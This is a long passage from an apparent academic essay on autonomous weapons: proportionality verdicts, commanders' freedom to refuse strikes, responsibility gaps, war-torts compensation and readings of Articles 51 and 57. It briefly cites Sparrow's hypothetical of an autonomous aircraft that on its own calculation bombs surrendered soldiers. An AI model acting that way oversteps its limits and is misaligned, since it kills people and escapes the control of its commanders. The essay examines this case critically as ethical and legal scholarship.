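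The commander's understanding of the verdict could still matter to the people in the town if the facts change. Suppose the machine gives its verdict at nine, and at ten, with communications down, the commander sees a school bus stop outside the command post. The strike may now be excessive, and the commander has to decide whether to call it off. A commander who knows what the verdict depended on can see that the bus matters, and might also see that a broken-down lorry would not, while one who knows only the verdict has to guess. This practical reason for wanting commanders to understand verdicts is strongest where the machine cannot reassess the strike as events change.

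A second reason is that when a commander relies on a machine, there may be nobody who understands why the strike is acceptable. Commanders already rely on military lawyers, and few people think a commander wrongs anyone by accepting a good lawyer's advice without being able to reconstruct the reasoning. But the lawyer has weighed the case and understands the reasons, even if the commander does not. The machine's designers understand how they built it, and the officers who tested it know its record, but neither group has considered this particular strike.

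On Semler's view, the machine itself might understand the reasons, in which case it would be much like the lawyer. If it doesn't, the army has put ten people at risk for good reasons that nobody grasped at the time. This objection resembles the claim that victims deserve the consideration of someone who knows what their lives are worth, and it has the same weakness. It identifies something missing but does not show that its absence harms the people in the town. They may reasonably want someone to have understood, but they might not accept any extra risk to get it.

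### The freedom not to strike

A commander who has found that the strike would not be excessive still has to decide whether to order it, because the proportionality rule forbids some attacks but never requires one. In the machine's version of the command-post case, the strike follows automatically from the verdict, so nobody considers whether to carry out an attack that the law merely allows.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, centres the case against autonomous weapons on the ability to refuse to kill. Soldiers have often failed to fire at the enemy even under orders. An autonomous weapon will attack the target it has selected, so nobody can reverse the decision to kill once the weapon is on its way. Leveringhaus grants that the enemy soldiers it kills have no right to be spared, but argues that morality involves more than rights and that killing someone is rarely desirable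 even when it is permissible.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build a legal argument on a similar idea. They object to autonomous weapons even if machines would be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law. The law of war, they say, treats violence as a compromise with a bad situation, so it permits force but never requires an army to attack every legitimate target. Autonomous weapons could replace that selective use of force with the most force the law allows, against every legitimate target, all the time.

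The main illustrations are the "naked soldier" stories in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, about men who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot, although the law allowed it. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man jump out of the opposing trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, partly because he had come to shoot "Fascists" and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Other soldiers in Walzer's stories spared men who were bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun.

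Shany and Shereshevsky think such stories are about choice, rather than compassion, as many writers assume. This lets them avoid the objection that soldiers feel rage as well as pity. They value a soldier's ability to step outside the logic of war at all, whether for a good reason, a bad one or none. They argue that this ability preserves the soldier's own humanity and lets the person being targeted hope that the outcome is not already fixed.

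The stories are about enemy soldiers, but a commander can hold back for the sake of bystanders too. Looking at the table of risks for the command post, the commander might decide that a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people is too high for this target, even though other reasonable officers would accept it. Such a refusal could matter a lot if, as Zając believes, the legal standard is more permissive than morality. Some lawful strikes would then be wrong, and a machine that was accurate only about the law would carry them out, while a commander who was free to refuse might not.

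Refusing can also be a mistake. In the earlier example, the command post was coordinating an attack that would kill eight soldiers. If the strike has an even chance of stopping that attack, then on average a commander who holds back spares 1.9 civilians and loses 4 soldiers. Some people would admire that decision, though the soldiers' families might not. Whether the freedom to hold back is a benefit therefore depends on how well the commander uses it, which makes it hard to defend separately from the commander's judgement.

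Freedom and judgement can nevertheless come apart, as the different versions of the command-post strike show.

| Arrangement | Has a person weighed this strike? | Can a person refuse it at the last moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander weighs the case and orders the strike | Yes | Yes |
| Officer glances at the machine's verdict and confirms it | No | Yes |
| Commander sets a limit of two deaths in the morning and the machine strikes later | Yes | No |
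| Machine reaches the verdict and strikes | No | No |

Someone who cares about judgement should prefer the commander's morning decision to the officer's glance, while someone who cares about the freedom to refuse should prefer the glance, as long as the officer really could say no. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Leveringhaus adds that where an operator has almost no chance of overriding a weapon, there is less reason to treat autonomous weapons as unique and more reason to worry about the weapons armies already have.

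High-altitude bombing raises a related difficulty, because a pilot cannot call back a bomb after releasing it, and an autonomous weapon might seem to differ only in taking longer to arrive. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot still has to decide to press the button over the target. That difference is partly one of timing. A bomb falls for less than a minute, during which little is likely to change, while a weapon that searches for targets for hours may meet the equivalent of the man with the trousers long after anyone could have called off the attack. The argument is therefore weaker for short missions and for weapons that an operator can recall.

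### Stricter limits, cruelty and who makes the choice

An army can order its machines to use less force than the law permits. Suppose the law would allow up to four expected deaths in a strike on the command post. The army could tell its machine to hold fire when it expects more than 1.5 deaths, or when the chance of ten or more deaths is higher than 5%. Either instruction would stop this strike. The machine might then consistently spare more people than a typical commander would. This is a good answer to Heyns, who feared that weapons set to the legal maximum would kill people whom soldiers would have let live.

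A stricter limit cannot cover everything that might move a person to hold back. Nobody at headquarters would have thought to write an exception for a soldier holding up his trousers, for example. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also suggest that the machine's restraint would still follow a script.

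The problem is probably not that the machine follows a script. An army could make its machine less scripted by having it refuse one lawful strike in ten at random. The people in the town could then hope for a reprieve that nobody could predict, but hardly anyone would think this had restored what was missing. Shany and Shereshevsky count even a soldier's "sheer whim" as valuable, though to the town a whim would look much the same as a random number. If the whim is better, it must be because a person had it. That makes the freedom to hold back mainly a good for the attacker, since a machine could also give the townspeople hope.

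People can also use their discretion cruelly. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a study by the US Army's medical command during the Iraq War, in which American troops admitted to or reported seeing a "staggering" number of war crimes. The freedom that let Orwell lower his rifle has also let other soldiers fire at people they had no right to shoot. An argument based on choice alone does little to distinguish Orwell from those soldiers, since they also chose what to do.

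An army can give its officers the power to cancel strikes but not to approve any that the machine has rejected. Officers could then be more merciful than the machine, but not more brutal. This takes time, and some cancellations will waste good opportunities or endanger the army's own soldiers. But because an army can limit discretion in this way, the possibility of cruelty is not a reason to remove it altogether.

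A one-way power can still be unfair. Imagine 100 lawful strikes like the one on the command post, half of them in a district that reminds the officers of home and half in one that doesn't. The officers cancel 20 in the familiar district and none in the other. On average this saves 38 lives, all of them in the familiar district. Orwell spared a man he recognised as someone like himself, and people find that recognition easier with some people than with others. MacIntosh argues that armies have to take people as they find them, "biases and all", but could make robots that enforce the law without bias, and that the rule of law favours using robots.

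The argument works well for prohibitions. If the law forbids excessive strikes, a machine that never carries one out has enforced it perfectly and without favouritism. But a permission does not require enforcement. The law does not settle which of the 100 permitted strikes to carry out, so a machine that carries out all of them is following a policy that somebody chose. That policy treats the two districts alike only because it cancels no permitted strikes in either. People in the unfamiliar district could fairly complain about the officers' bias, but the 20 cancelled strikes put them in no more danger.

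Since someone chose the policy, perhaps the freedom to hold back has only moved to whoever deploys the machine. Leveringhaus partly agrees, saying that the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers makes the "macro-choice" and the weapon makes only the "micro-choice" of which soldier to attack. Burri, quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, thinks a conscientious commander can use machines that are not sophisticated moral thinkers, as long as the commander sends them only where the conditions for permissible killing are clear. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones and argues that a weapon acting without supervision can still extend the will of the person who deploys it.

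This fits the commander who set a limit in the morning. He or she had the command post in mind, could have decided to leave it alone, and chose how many deaths to accept. The machine applies that decision a few hours later. The commander chose freely, but could not take account of anything that happened afterwards.

It fits much less well when the machine also works out what each target is worth and whether that justifies the deaths. The officer who switched it on chose to fight with such a machine, and may have chosen carefully. But that officer had no particular command post in mind and never had the chance to spare this one. The officer could have refused to use the machine, but that would have meant giving up every other strike it might have made that week.

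## Who answers for a machine's verdict

Suppose the army strikes the command post, the one-in-ten outcome happens, and ten civilians die. A relative of one of them asks the army why. If a machine worked out what the command post was worth and whether that justified the risk, it is not obvious who should reply. Most writers on accountability have discussed a different case, in which a machine kills people it should not have killed and nobody seems to be at fault.

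### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary products, it is usually clear who has control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

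Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines go on learning while in use. In one example, a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some errors. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person had enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

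Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. In the paper's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who could be charged when there is no pilot.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could not predict or control, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

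The commander seems a better candidate, since we blame officers who order a barrage for the shells that land off target. Sparrow objects that this treats a weapon designed to choose its own targets as if it were just inaccurate. Blaming an officer for the weapon's choices becomes less fair the more the weapon really does choose.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way other people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and an army would then have as much reason to keep it out of danger as a human soldier. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but do not understand enough to deserve blame. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they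 may kill or to the officer who has to take the blame.

This argument depends on what counts as control. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed strikes, an officer who uses the machine knows that it will approve about ten disproportionate ones, but cannot know which. Matthias dismisses such statistics as no help in assigning responsibility. They don't help identify who decided on a particular strike, but they do bear on whether the officer should have used the machine, and we often blame people for taking a risk whose size they knew.

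The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends blaming the machine. It argues that a useful military robot would need something like guilt, an internal state that makes it revise its behaviour when people criticise it, and that the robot could have this without feeling pain. People might accept this. In one experiment, a robot wrongly insisted that participants had lost a game, and 65% of them held it accountable to some degree, while none would have said the same of a vending machine. This is evidence of how people react to robots, but it is little evidence of what robots deserve. Besides, this kind of guilt is meant to correct errors, and a machine that reached the correct verdict on the command post has no error to correct.

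### Blame in criminal law

Heller replies that the gap in criminal law is narrower than critics suggest, and that the same gap exists with human soldiers. A war crime generally requires someone to have intended the harm, known that it was virtually certain or, in some cases, knowingly risked it. A court can convict anyone involved with the machine who had one of these states of mind. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. If the officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake but the programmer did, the programmer is guilty of aiding the crime. Critics worry that when many people are involved with a weapon, each can blame the others, but Heller points out that their number also makes it more likely that one of them knew about the flaw.

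Heller accepts that nobody is criminally responsible if nobody knew that a machine's attack would be disproportionate, but says the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake. For example, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing the attack to be proportionate because only a few civilians are there, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. The soldier has committed no war crime, so there is no crime that the soldier's commander could be liable for failing to prevent or punish.

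A court may be able to convict a commander even if nobody can tell who committed the crime. In the *Orić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller concludes that critics would have to show that machines make blameless errors more often than soldiers do.

As a reply about criminal law, this is convincing. Human decisions often leave nobody to blame either. After the American military bombed a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, killing 42 staff and patients, a general told a Senate committee that it was a mistake. *'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses this case alongside a 2019 strike that killed dozens of women and children, after which the military concluded that any civilian deaths were accidental.

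But the soldier who fired at the depot can still tell the families what he or she saw and why the attack seemed worth the risk. A person can owe that explanation without having committed a crime. Heller's comparison suggests that soldiers and machines leave similar gaps in blame, but it doesn't show whether they leave similar gaps in explanation.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Some writers would hold whoever deploys the machine responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the office.

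An agreement like this would meet Sparrow's worry about unfairness to officers, as long as they were free to refuse it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. The system formally needs her approval for each shot, but Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes she had no time to notice.

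An officer who has freely agreed to take responsibility for a strike can resign or accept a punishment and still be unable to explain it. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but may have no idea where the money went.

Simpson places the main responsibility higher up, with the people and institutions that authorise a system and regulate its use. Simpson argues that somebody is always responsible in this sense, though perhaps nobody deserves blame if the risk was worth taking. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and warns against treating a machine's output as "moral insulation". This view seems right about blame. But a ministry buys a system because of its test results and cost, and those reasons don't answer the relative's question about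 one command post.

### Making states pay

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026) applies the general rules of state responsibility to AI. Under these rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. If a state's own forces use the machine, their conduct is easy to attribute to the state because armed forces are part of it.

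Holding a foreign state responsible is harder if the system's user is an armed group that the state supports. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state directed or enforced the violations, and Zigane thinks this would be extremely difficult to prove when the system's workings are opaque. Zigane prefers the Yugoslavia tribunal's looser test, under which helping to organise or plan the group's operations can be enough.

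But a correct verdict does not breach the proportionality rule, so on these principles the state owes the relative nothing for it. The compensation article of Additional Protocol I, which Reisman quotes in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, also applies only to a party that violates the rules.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this an accountability gap built into the law of war. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone must pay damages, even if no one committed a crime. Crootof proposes that states pay for the harm they cause civilians in armed conflict, whether their acts were lawful or unlawful. Victims would not have to prove that any individual was at fault.

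The table shows how much this would change for the 1,000 proposed strikes. It assumes that every wrongly approved strike breaches the proportionality rule and that no other strike does.

| Who reviews the strikes | Total deaths | Deaths from unlawful strikes | Share of deaths for which the state owes compensation now | Share under war torts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 1,670 | 150 | 9% | 100% |
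| Machine with 10 errors | 1,570 | 50 | 3% | 100% |
| Machine with no errors | 1,520 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

As the verdicts become more accurate, fewer people die, but a larger share of the bereaved families have no claim. With a perfect machine, no bereaved family would have a claim. The proposal therefore matters most when the machine is accurate.

Crootof also expects payment to give states a reason to reduce harm. Suppose a state must pay £100,000 per death. The strike on the command post then has an expected cost of £190,000. If a drone finds that the clinic next door is empty, the expected number of deaths falls to 1.0 and the cost to £100,000, so sending the drone may save money. This incentive works whether a commander or a machine reaches the verdict, though it would do little to restrain an army with plenty of money.

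*War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, based on an American programme from the Second World War that compensates civilian contractors for war injuries. It adds that paying every civilian victim would make the true costs of war visible.

The relative may need money more than an explanation, but a payment can also take the place of an explanation. If the state pays without anyone having to prove fault, nobody has to investigate why the strike happened, and the relative may never find out what the target was.

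### When the verdict is correct

If the verdict on the command post was correct, the army took a permissible risk that turned out badly. Nobody committed a war crime, so there is no wrongful killing for which nobody can be blamed, and the usual argument from the responsibility gap does not apply.

But Sparrow also claims, more broadly, that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death in war, and that grieving relatives are entitled to an answer about why the person died, "which includes both knowing who is responsible and what their reasons were". They are entitled to this even if the death was not wrongful. Matthias likewise says that calling someone responsible can mean that they are open to blame or praise, or that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked.

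Answerability is having to explain a decision in this way. If a patient dies in an operation that the surgeon performed properly, the surgeon deserves no blame, but the family would still expect the surgeon to come out and talk to them. Replies about who is to blame do not meet this expectation, and neither does compensation.

### What the army could tell the relative

The relative could ask the same questions of a commander who weighed the strike, a commander who accepted the machine's verdict, or an official who has only the system's log.

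| Question | Commander who weighed the strike | Commander who accepted the machine's verdict | Official with only the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk did you expect? | A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people | The same, if he or she read the estimate | The same, from the log |
| Why was the command post worth it? | It was directing an attack that would have killed eight soldiers | The machine has an excellent record | The value the machine gave the target |
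| Why didn't you wait? | The attack was about to begin | Perhaps no idea | Whatever the log contains about timing |
| Would you do it again? | A considered yes or no | Yes, while the machine's record stays good | The same inputs would give the same output |

The commander who accepted the machine's verdict would have the same reasons for trusting it about any other target. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander in this position. An ally's AI system recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and a lawyer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander authorises the strike and it goes as planned. The commander then thinks about it for six months.

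The Cove's article suggests that after such strikes, units record which model they used, its confidence level, how they verified its recommendation and whether they had doubts about its training data. This record would help an investigator, but a relative who read it would not learn why the target was worth the danger.

The commander who weighed the strike can give relatives a better answer than a machine can, but only if the army allows it. Armies keep their proportionality verdicts secret, and few relatives will meet the commander. Commanders may also improve their reasons in hindsight without meaning to, which cannot happen to an unaltered log. An army that published its machine's logs could therefore tell relatives more than an army whose thoughtful commanders said nothing.

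### An explanation from the machine

Suppose the machine produces an explanation before the strike. It describes the attack the command post is directing, the eight soldiers likely to die, and the reasons for not waiting until the streets are empty. It also gives the number of expected deaths at which the machine would have held fire. Suppose too that these considerations actually determined the verdict. The relative would then know why the strike was justified, perhaps in more detail than a commander could provide.

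The explanation gives the relative a large part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed, but it does not identify anyone who held those reasons and acted on them. If the relative argues that the army should have given more weight to the people in the town, a commander can change their mind or defend the original judgement. It is hard to say how much this is worth, and some relatives might prefer a full explanation that no person answers for to an evasive letter from a general.

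A machine's verdict may not always have an explanation that people can follow. Simpson recalls a 2016 match of the board game Go in which the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that at first baffled experts. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played the move, and later commentators thought it had won the game. Simpson expects military AI to give equally surprising advice. If a machine assessed the value of the command post for reasons that no officer could understand, the army could have a correct verdict but be unable to explain it to the relative.

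Simpson nevertheless thinks that commanders have a duty to follow a system known to achieve their objectives with less risk to soldiers and civilians. Patients may accept worse odds because they want to understand their treatment, but they are risking their own lives, and a commander cannot make that choice for other people. This is a strong objection to keeping decisions explainable when that means more people die. It does not apply when a commander would have reached the same verdict at the same risk.

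An officer could answer for the machine's verdict by adopting it afterwards. Suppose a general studies the machine's explanation the day after the strike, agrees with it and tells the relative so. Ministers do something similar when they answer for decisions made by officials they have never met. The relative now has someone to argue with, who may also be able to change the machine's limits. But the general's agreement had no effect on the strike, which would have killed the same ten people even if the general had disagreed.

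The general's agreement does make a difference if the general studies the explanation beforehand, with time to check it and the power to refuse. But then a person has weighed the case and the machine has only advised, so this arrangement keeps human judgement rather than replacing it. It also works only if the general does not simply defer to the machine.

### Contesting the verdict

So far we have assumed that the verdict was correct, but the relative has no way of knowing this. In the example of 1,000 proposed strikes, 50 of the 1,570 people who die under the machine's review die in disproportionate strikes. An army that reassures every family by citing the machine's record will therefore be wrong about roughly one death in 31. To find out whether the death in their family was one of these, the relative needs someone independent to examine the reasons for that strike.

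This is possible even when the verdict comes from a machine. Investigators could run the machine again with the clinic empty instead of full and see whether the verdict changes, whereas a commander can only guess what he or she would have done. The investigators need access to the records and the power to make the army respond. If the relative accepts the machine's facts but thinks its limit was too high, the relative can challenge whoever set it.

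Knowing that they will have to answer such questions may also make people more careful. Fear of an inquiry might influence the officials who set a machine's limits, though not the machine itself. The verdict on the command post is assumed to be accurate, so more care would not have improved it, but more care could still affect other decisions, such as how many strikes to propose.

Knowing they may have to justify their decisions can also make people worse at their jobs. If Simpson is right that officers who follow an authorised system as instructed are free from blame, an officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that decision alone. Officers who mainly want to avoid trouble will follow the machine even when they suspect it is mistaken.

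### Authority and credit

The relative might also ask what gave anyone the right to put the town at risk. Perhaps a machine, like the court clerk who passes the correct sentence, lacks the authority to decide. But the commander probably lacks authority over the people in the town too, since they did not choose the government that appointed the commander and cannot vote it out.

According to The Cove's article, every Australian strike draws its legitimacy from the Australian people, and the commander answers to them and to Australian law. If so, the citizens of the attacking state have a good reason to want a human commander, because they can reasonably insist that someone who holds office under their laws make the decision. This gives the relative less reason to want one, since the relative never gave authority to either the commander or the machine.

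Correct verdicts also raise a problem about praise. Simpson argues that if commanders who follow the system deserve no blame for bad outcomes, they deserve no praise for good ones. This leaves a merit gap, where nobody earns credit for a right decision. Suppose the machine holds fire because the clinic is full, and the patients live. The engineers can take some credit for a good system, and officials for a careful limit, but none of them decided to spare these patients.

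This hardly matters to the patients compared with being alive. It could matter more to the army, which promotes officers partly for their judgement and would have less evidence of it if machines reached the verdicts. The people who later set the machine's limits, or decide whether it is still fit to use, might never have had to judge whether a strike was proportionate themselves.

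## What the law of war says about who must judge

If states had agreed that a person must reach every proportionality verdict, the relative of someone killed at the command post would have a simpler complaint, that the machine's strike was unlawful however good its verdict was. Such an agreement would show what governments have accepted, which may differ from what is right. For example, states may leave out a good rule because a powerful army objects to it.

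### The wording of Articles 51 and 57

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which contains the proportionality rule, forbids disproportionate attacks without specifying who must assess them. Article 57 comes closer by giving three duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimise incidental harm, and "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm.

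"Those who plan or decide" are presumably people, since the drafters were writing in the 1970s, but what kind of duty they have is less clear. Someone who has a duty to pay the right amount of tax can let software work out the sum, and fulfils the duty if the sum is right. A juror has a duty to consider the evidence, and fails in it by voting a certain way only because a reliable program said to, even if the vote is correct. If Article 57 is like the tax rule, officers comply as long as they launch no excessive attack, but if it is like the juror's duty, they must also do the weighing themselves.

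The third duty fits the tax reading better. An officer who relies on an accurate machine does refrain from launching excessive attacks, and the phrase "may be expected" doesn't specify who must form the expectation. The phrase "if it becomes apparent", in the rule on cancelling attacks, doesn't specify to whom either, and a weapon already over the town may be best placed to detect that the clinic is filling up.

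The word "feasible" might support using machines for estimates, which hardly anyone disputes. If a program predicts incidental harm better than the staff can, an officer who leaves it switched off has arguably not done everything feasible. But the drafters applied that word to verification and precautions, not to the comparison of harm with advantage, so the argument does not extend to that comparison.

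Road traffic law offers a useful comparison. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and defines a driver as a person. For self-driving cars, states added an article, in force since 2022, that lets a suitable automated system satisfy this requirement. A critic of autonomous weapons could argue that Article 57 needs a similar amendment before a machine can replace the people who decide. A defender could answer that the traffic treaty explicitly required a driver, whereas no article of the Protocol requires a human assessor.

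### An analysis without a required analyst

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, defends something like the tax reading. Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Jensen says the legal standard should be the "best application possible" of the rules, rather than the best humanly possible.

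The drafting history is part of the evidence. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that "those who plan or decide" was ambiguous and might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belong to the high command. Several other delegations agreed. But according to the official 1987 commentary, a very large majority wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. Jensen concludes that the phrase covers all levels of command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle.

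The ICRC reads the same rules as closer to the juror's duty. In a passage that Jensen quotes, it says they require "context-specific judgements" from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that any AI system must enable combatants to make these judgements. It also considers human agency in decisions to use force ethically necessary.

Jensen answers that states have never agreed on this. In 2019 Greece and Germany took the law to require some human control over selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom replied that direct human involvement in every detail of a system's action might not be practical or desirable. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen also quotes, regards the focus on humans as a product of the law's history and thinks lawyers should explore alternatives.

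Jensen seems right that the text does not clearly require human judgement. But the delegates in the 1970s were arguing about rank and had no reason to decide whether a machine could do an officer's weighing, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have allowed it.

Jensen's reading also leaves a difficulty about the officer who orders the weapon into battle, who has duties under Article 57. If the machine works out what each target is worth, the officer can form an expectation only about the machine's record, not about the command post in particular. Whether this is enough depends partly on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle whether forty strikes by one weapon over a week are one attack or forty. If they are one attack, the officer can assess it when activating the weapon, but if they are forty,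 the ICRC's reading requires someone to judge each of them.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, raises two further worries about terms such as "excessive". First, their vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets commanders use expert judgement and obliges them to defend it later. Second, a system can hardly learn from labelled examples if nobody can label them precisely. An accurate machine would remove the second worry, which is about performance, but not the first. An army could partly address the first by letting investigators examine the machine's reasons.

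### *Galić* and the Rome Statute

International criminal courts have had to decide how to test a proportionality verdict. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, after sensibly considering the information "available to him or her", could have foreseen excessive casualties. In the case of a shelled football match, they found that even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers present, an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children, would clearly have been excessive.

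The person in this test is imaginary, like the reasonable commander. Whether attackers pass it doesn't depend on how carefully they thought, or whether they thought at all. The words "him or her" show that the judges assumed a human attacker, as any criminal court would, but they were describing how to assess an attack afterwards.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher threshold for punishment. Launching an attack is a war crime if the attacker knows that the incidental harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. An attack can therefore breach the proportionality rule without being a crime.

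Under a footnote in the *Elements of Crimes*, a document that accompanies the Statute, a perpetrator must "make the value judgement" about excessiveness to have the required knowledge. Read literally, this means that an officer who leaves the weighing to a machine and never forms a view does not commit this crime, even if the machine is badly wrong. That would make it harder to hold people liable for unlawful attacks. But the footnote does not create a duty to judge, because it only describes what makes someone guilty, and no one is guilty of this crime if the harm is not excessive.

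### War as the use of state power

If the law of war does not clearly reserve the verdict to a person, administrative law might. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compare modern warfare to administrative action, such as when officials refuse a licence or deport someone. Most wars are now fought between a state and an armed group, with no clear limits of place or time. Lieblich and Benvenisti expect advanced armies to use autonomous weapons mainly in failing states, among civilians whom nobody protects. The army then has power over individuals much as an official does.

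Officials with that kind of power must exercise discretion before they use it, and the people affected have a right to due process. An official who refuses every application because of a policy settled last year, without considering whether this applicant is an exception, acts unlawfully even if the refusal was sensible. Lieblich and Benvenisti think an army does something similar when it transfers decisions about people's basic rights to a computer, because someone fixed the program in advance and running it is no substitute for considering the case when it arises. They develop the argument in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016) and call the existing debate, which sets outcomes against absolute prohibitions, unsatisfying.

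In German domestic law, the Administrative Procedure Act has since 2017 allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions only where a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. A speeding fine might qualify, but a proportionality verdict in a close case, where reasonable officers could disagree, would not. The rule does not bind armies abroad, but it shows that lawmakers can value discretion separately from accuracy.

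Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is weakest where it claims that a program cannot supply live discretion. A machine that calls off the strike because the clinic has filled up is responding to new facts. Its designers may have fixed the weight it gives to those facts, but officials follow policies too, and courts usually allow this as long as the official remains willing to make exceptions. A machine that was accurate even in unusual cases would make the right exceptions. To object to such a machine, Lieblich and Benvenisti would have to hold that only a person can exercise discretion, whatever the program does. Their argument is also narrower than a general ban, since they say it applies mainly to wars in which a powerful state fights among people it does not answer to.

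The legal scholar Bassok objects that human soldiers do not exercise this discretion either. Bassok relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of orders as exclusionary reasons. An order gives a soldier a reason to do something and a reason not to act on their own view of its merits. Orders would be pointless if soldiers had to reconsider the merits each time. The law broadly reflects this. Soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, but they may have a defence if they carried out one that was less obviously unlawful.

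Jensen recounts an exchange that supports Bassok. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, argued that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, with no awareness of the situation, is not really exercising control. Merel Ekelhof replied with the example of a fighter pilot sent to bomb an enemy position. A targeting team that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the pilot relies on its work.

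This reply is good if Lieblich and Benvenisti mean that whoever fires must exercise discretion. It is weaker for proportionality verdicts, because somebody usually weighed the case before giving the pilot the order, whereas nobody did in the machine's strike on the command post. The drafting history of Article 57 also counts against extending Bassok's point to every subordinate, since most delegations wanted the duties to apply to junior officers in close combat.

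Bassok thinks soldiers differ from machines in emotion rather than reason. Lawyers may clear an order that still "pierces the human eye", and a soldier may refuse it out of revulsion. If the machine has accurately judged the strike proportionate, there is no breach of the proportionality rule for the refusal to prevent. The refusal could still prevent a lawful strike that someone finds intolerable, and the freedom to refuse on that ground is close to the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

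### The right to life and the Martens Clause

The Human Rights Committee monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. Its 2018 *General Comment No. 36*, on the right to life, expresses concern about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It concludes that states should not develop or use such weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. General comments are influential but do not bind states.

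The mention of compassion suggests a worry that better performance would not remove. But the Committee's test is conformity with the law, and in the same comment it accepts that killing in accordance with the law of war does not generally violate the right to life. A machine that reliably obeyed the proportionality rule would meet much of that test, though the Committee was also concerned about who would be legally responsible.

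The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, applies where no treaty covers a case. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". One delegation at the Geneva talks called the clause customary law and welcomed a reference to it because ethical considerations are relevant to autonomous weapons, according to a United Nations transcript.

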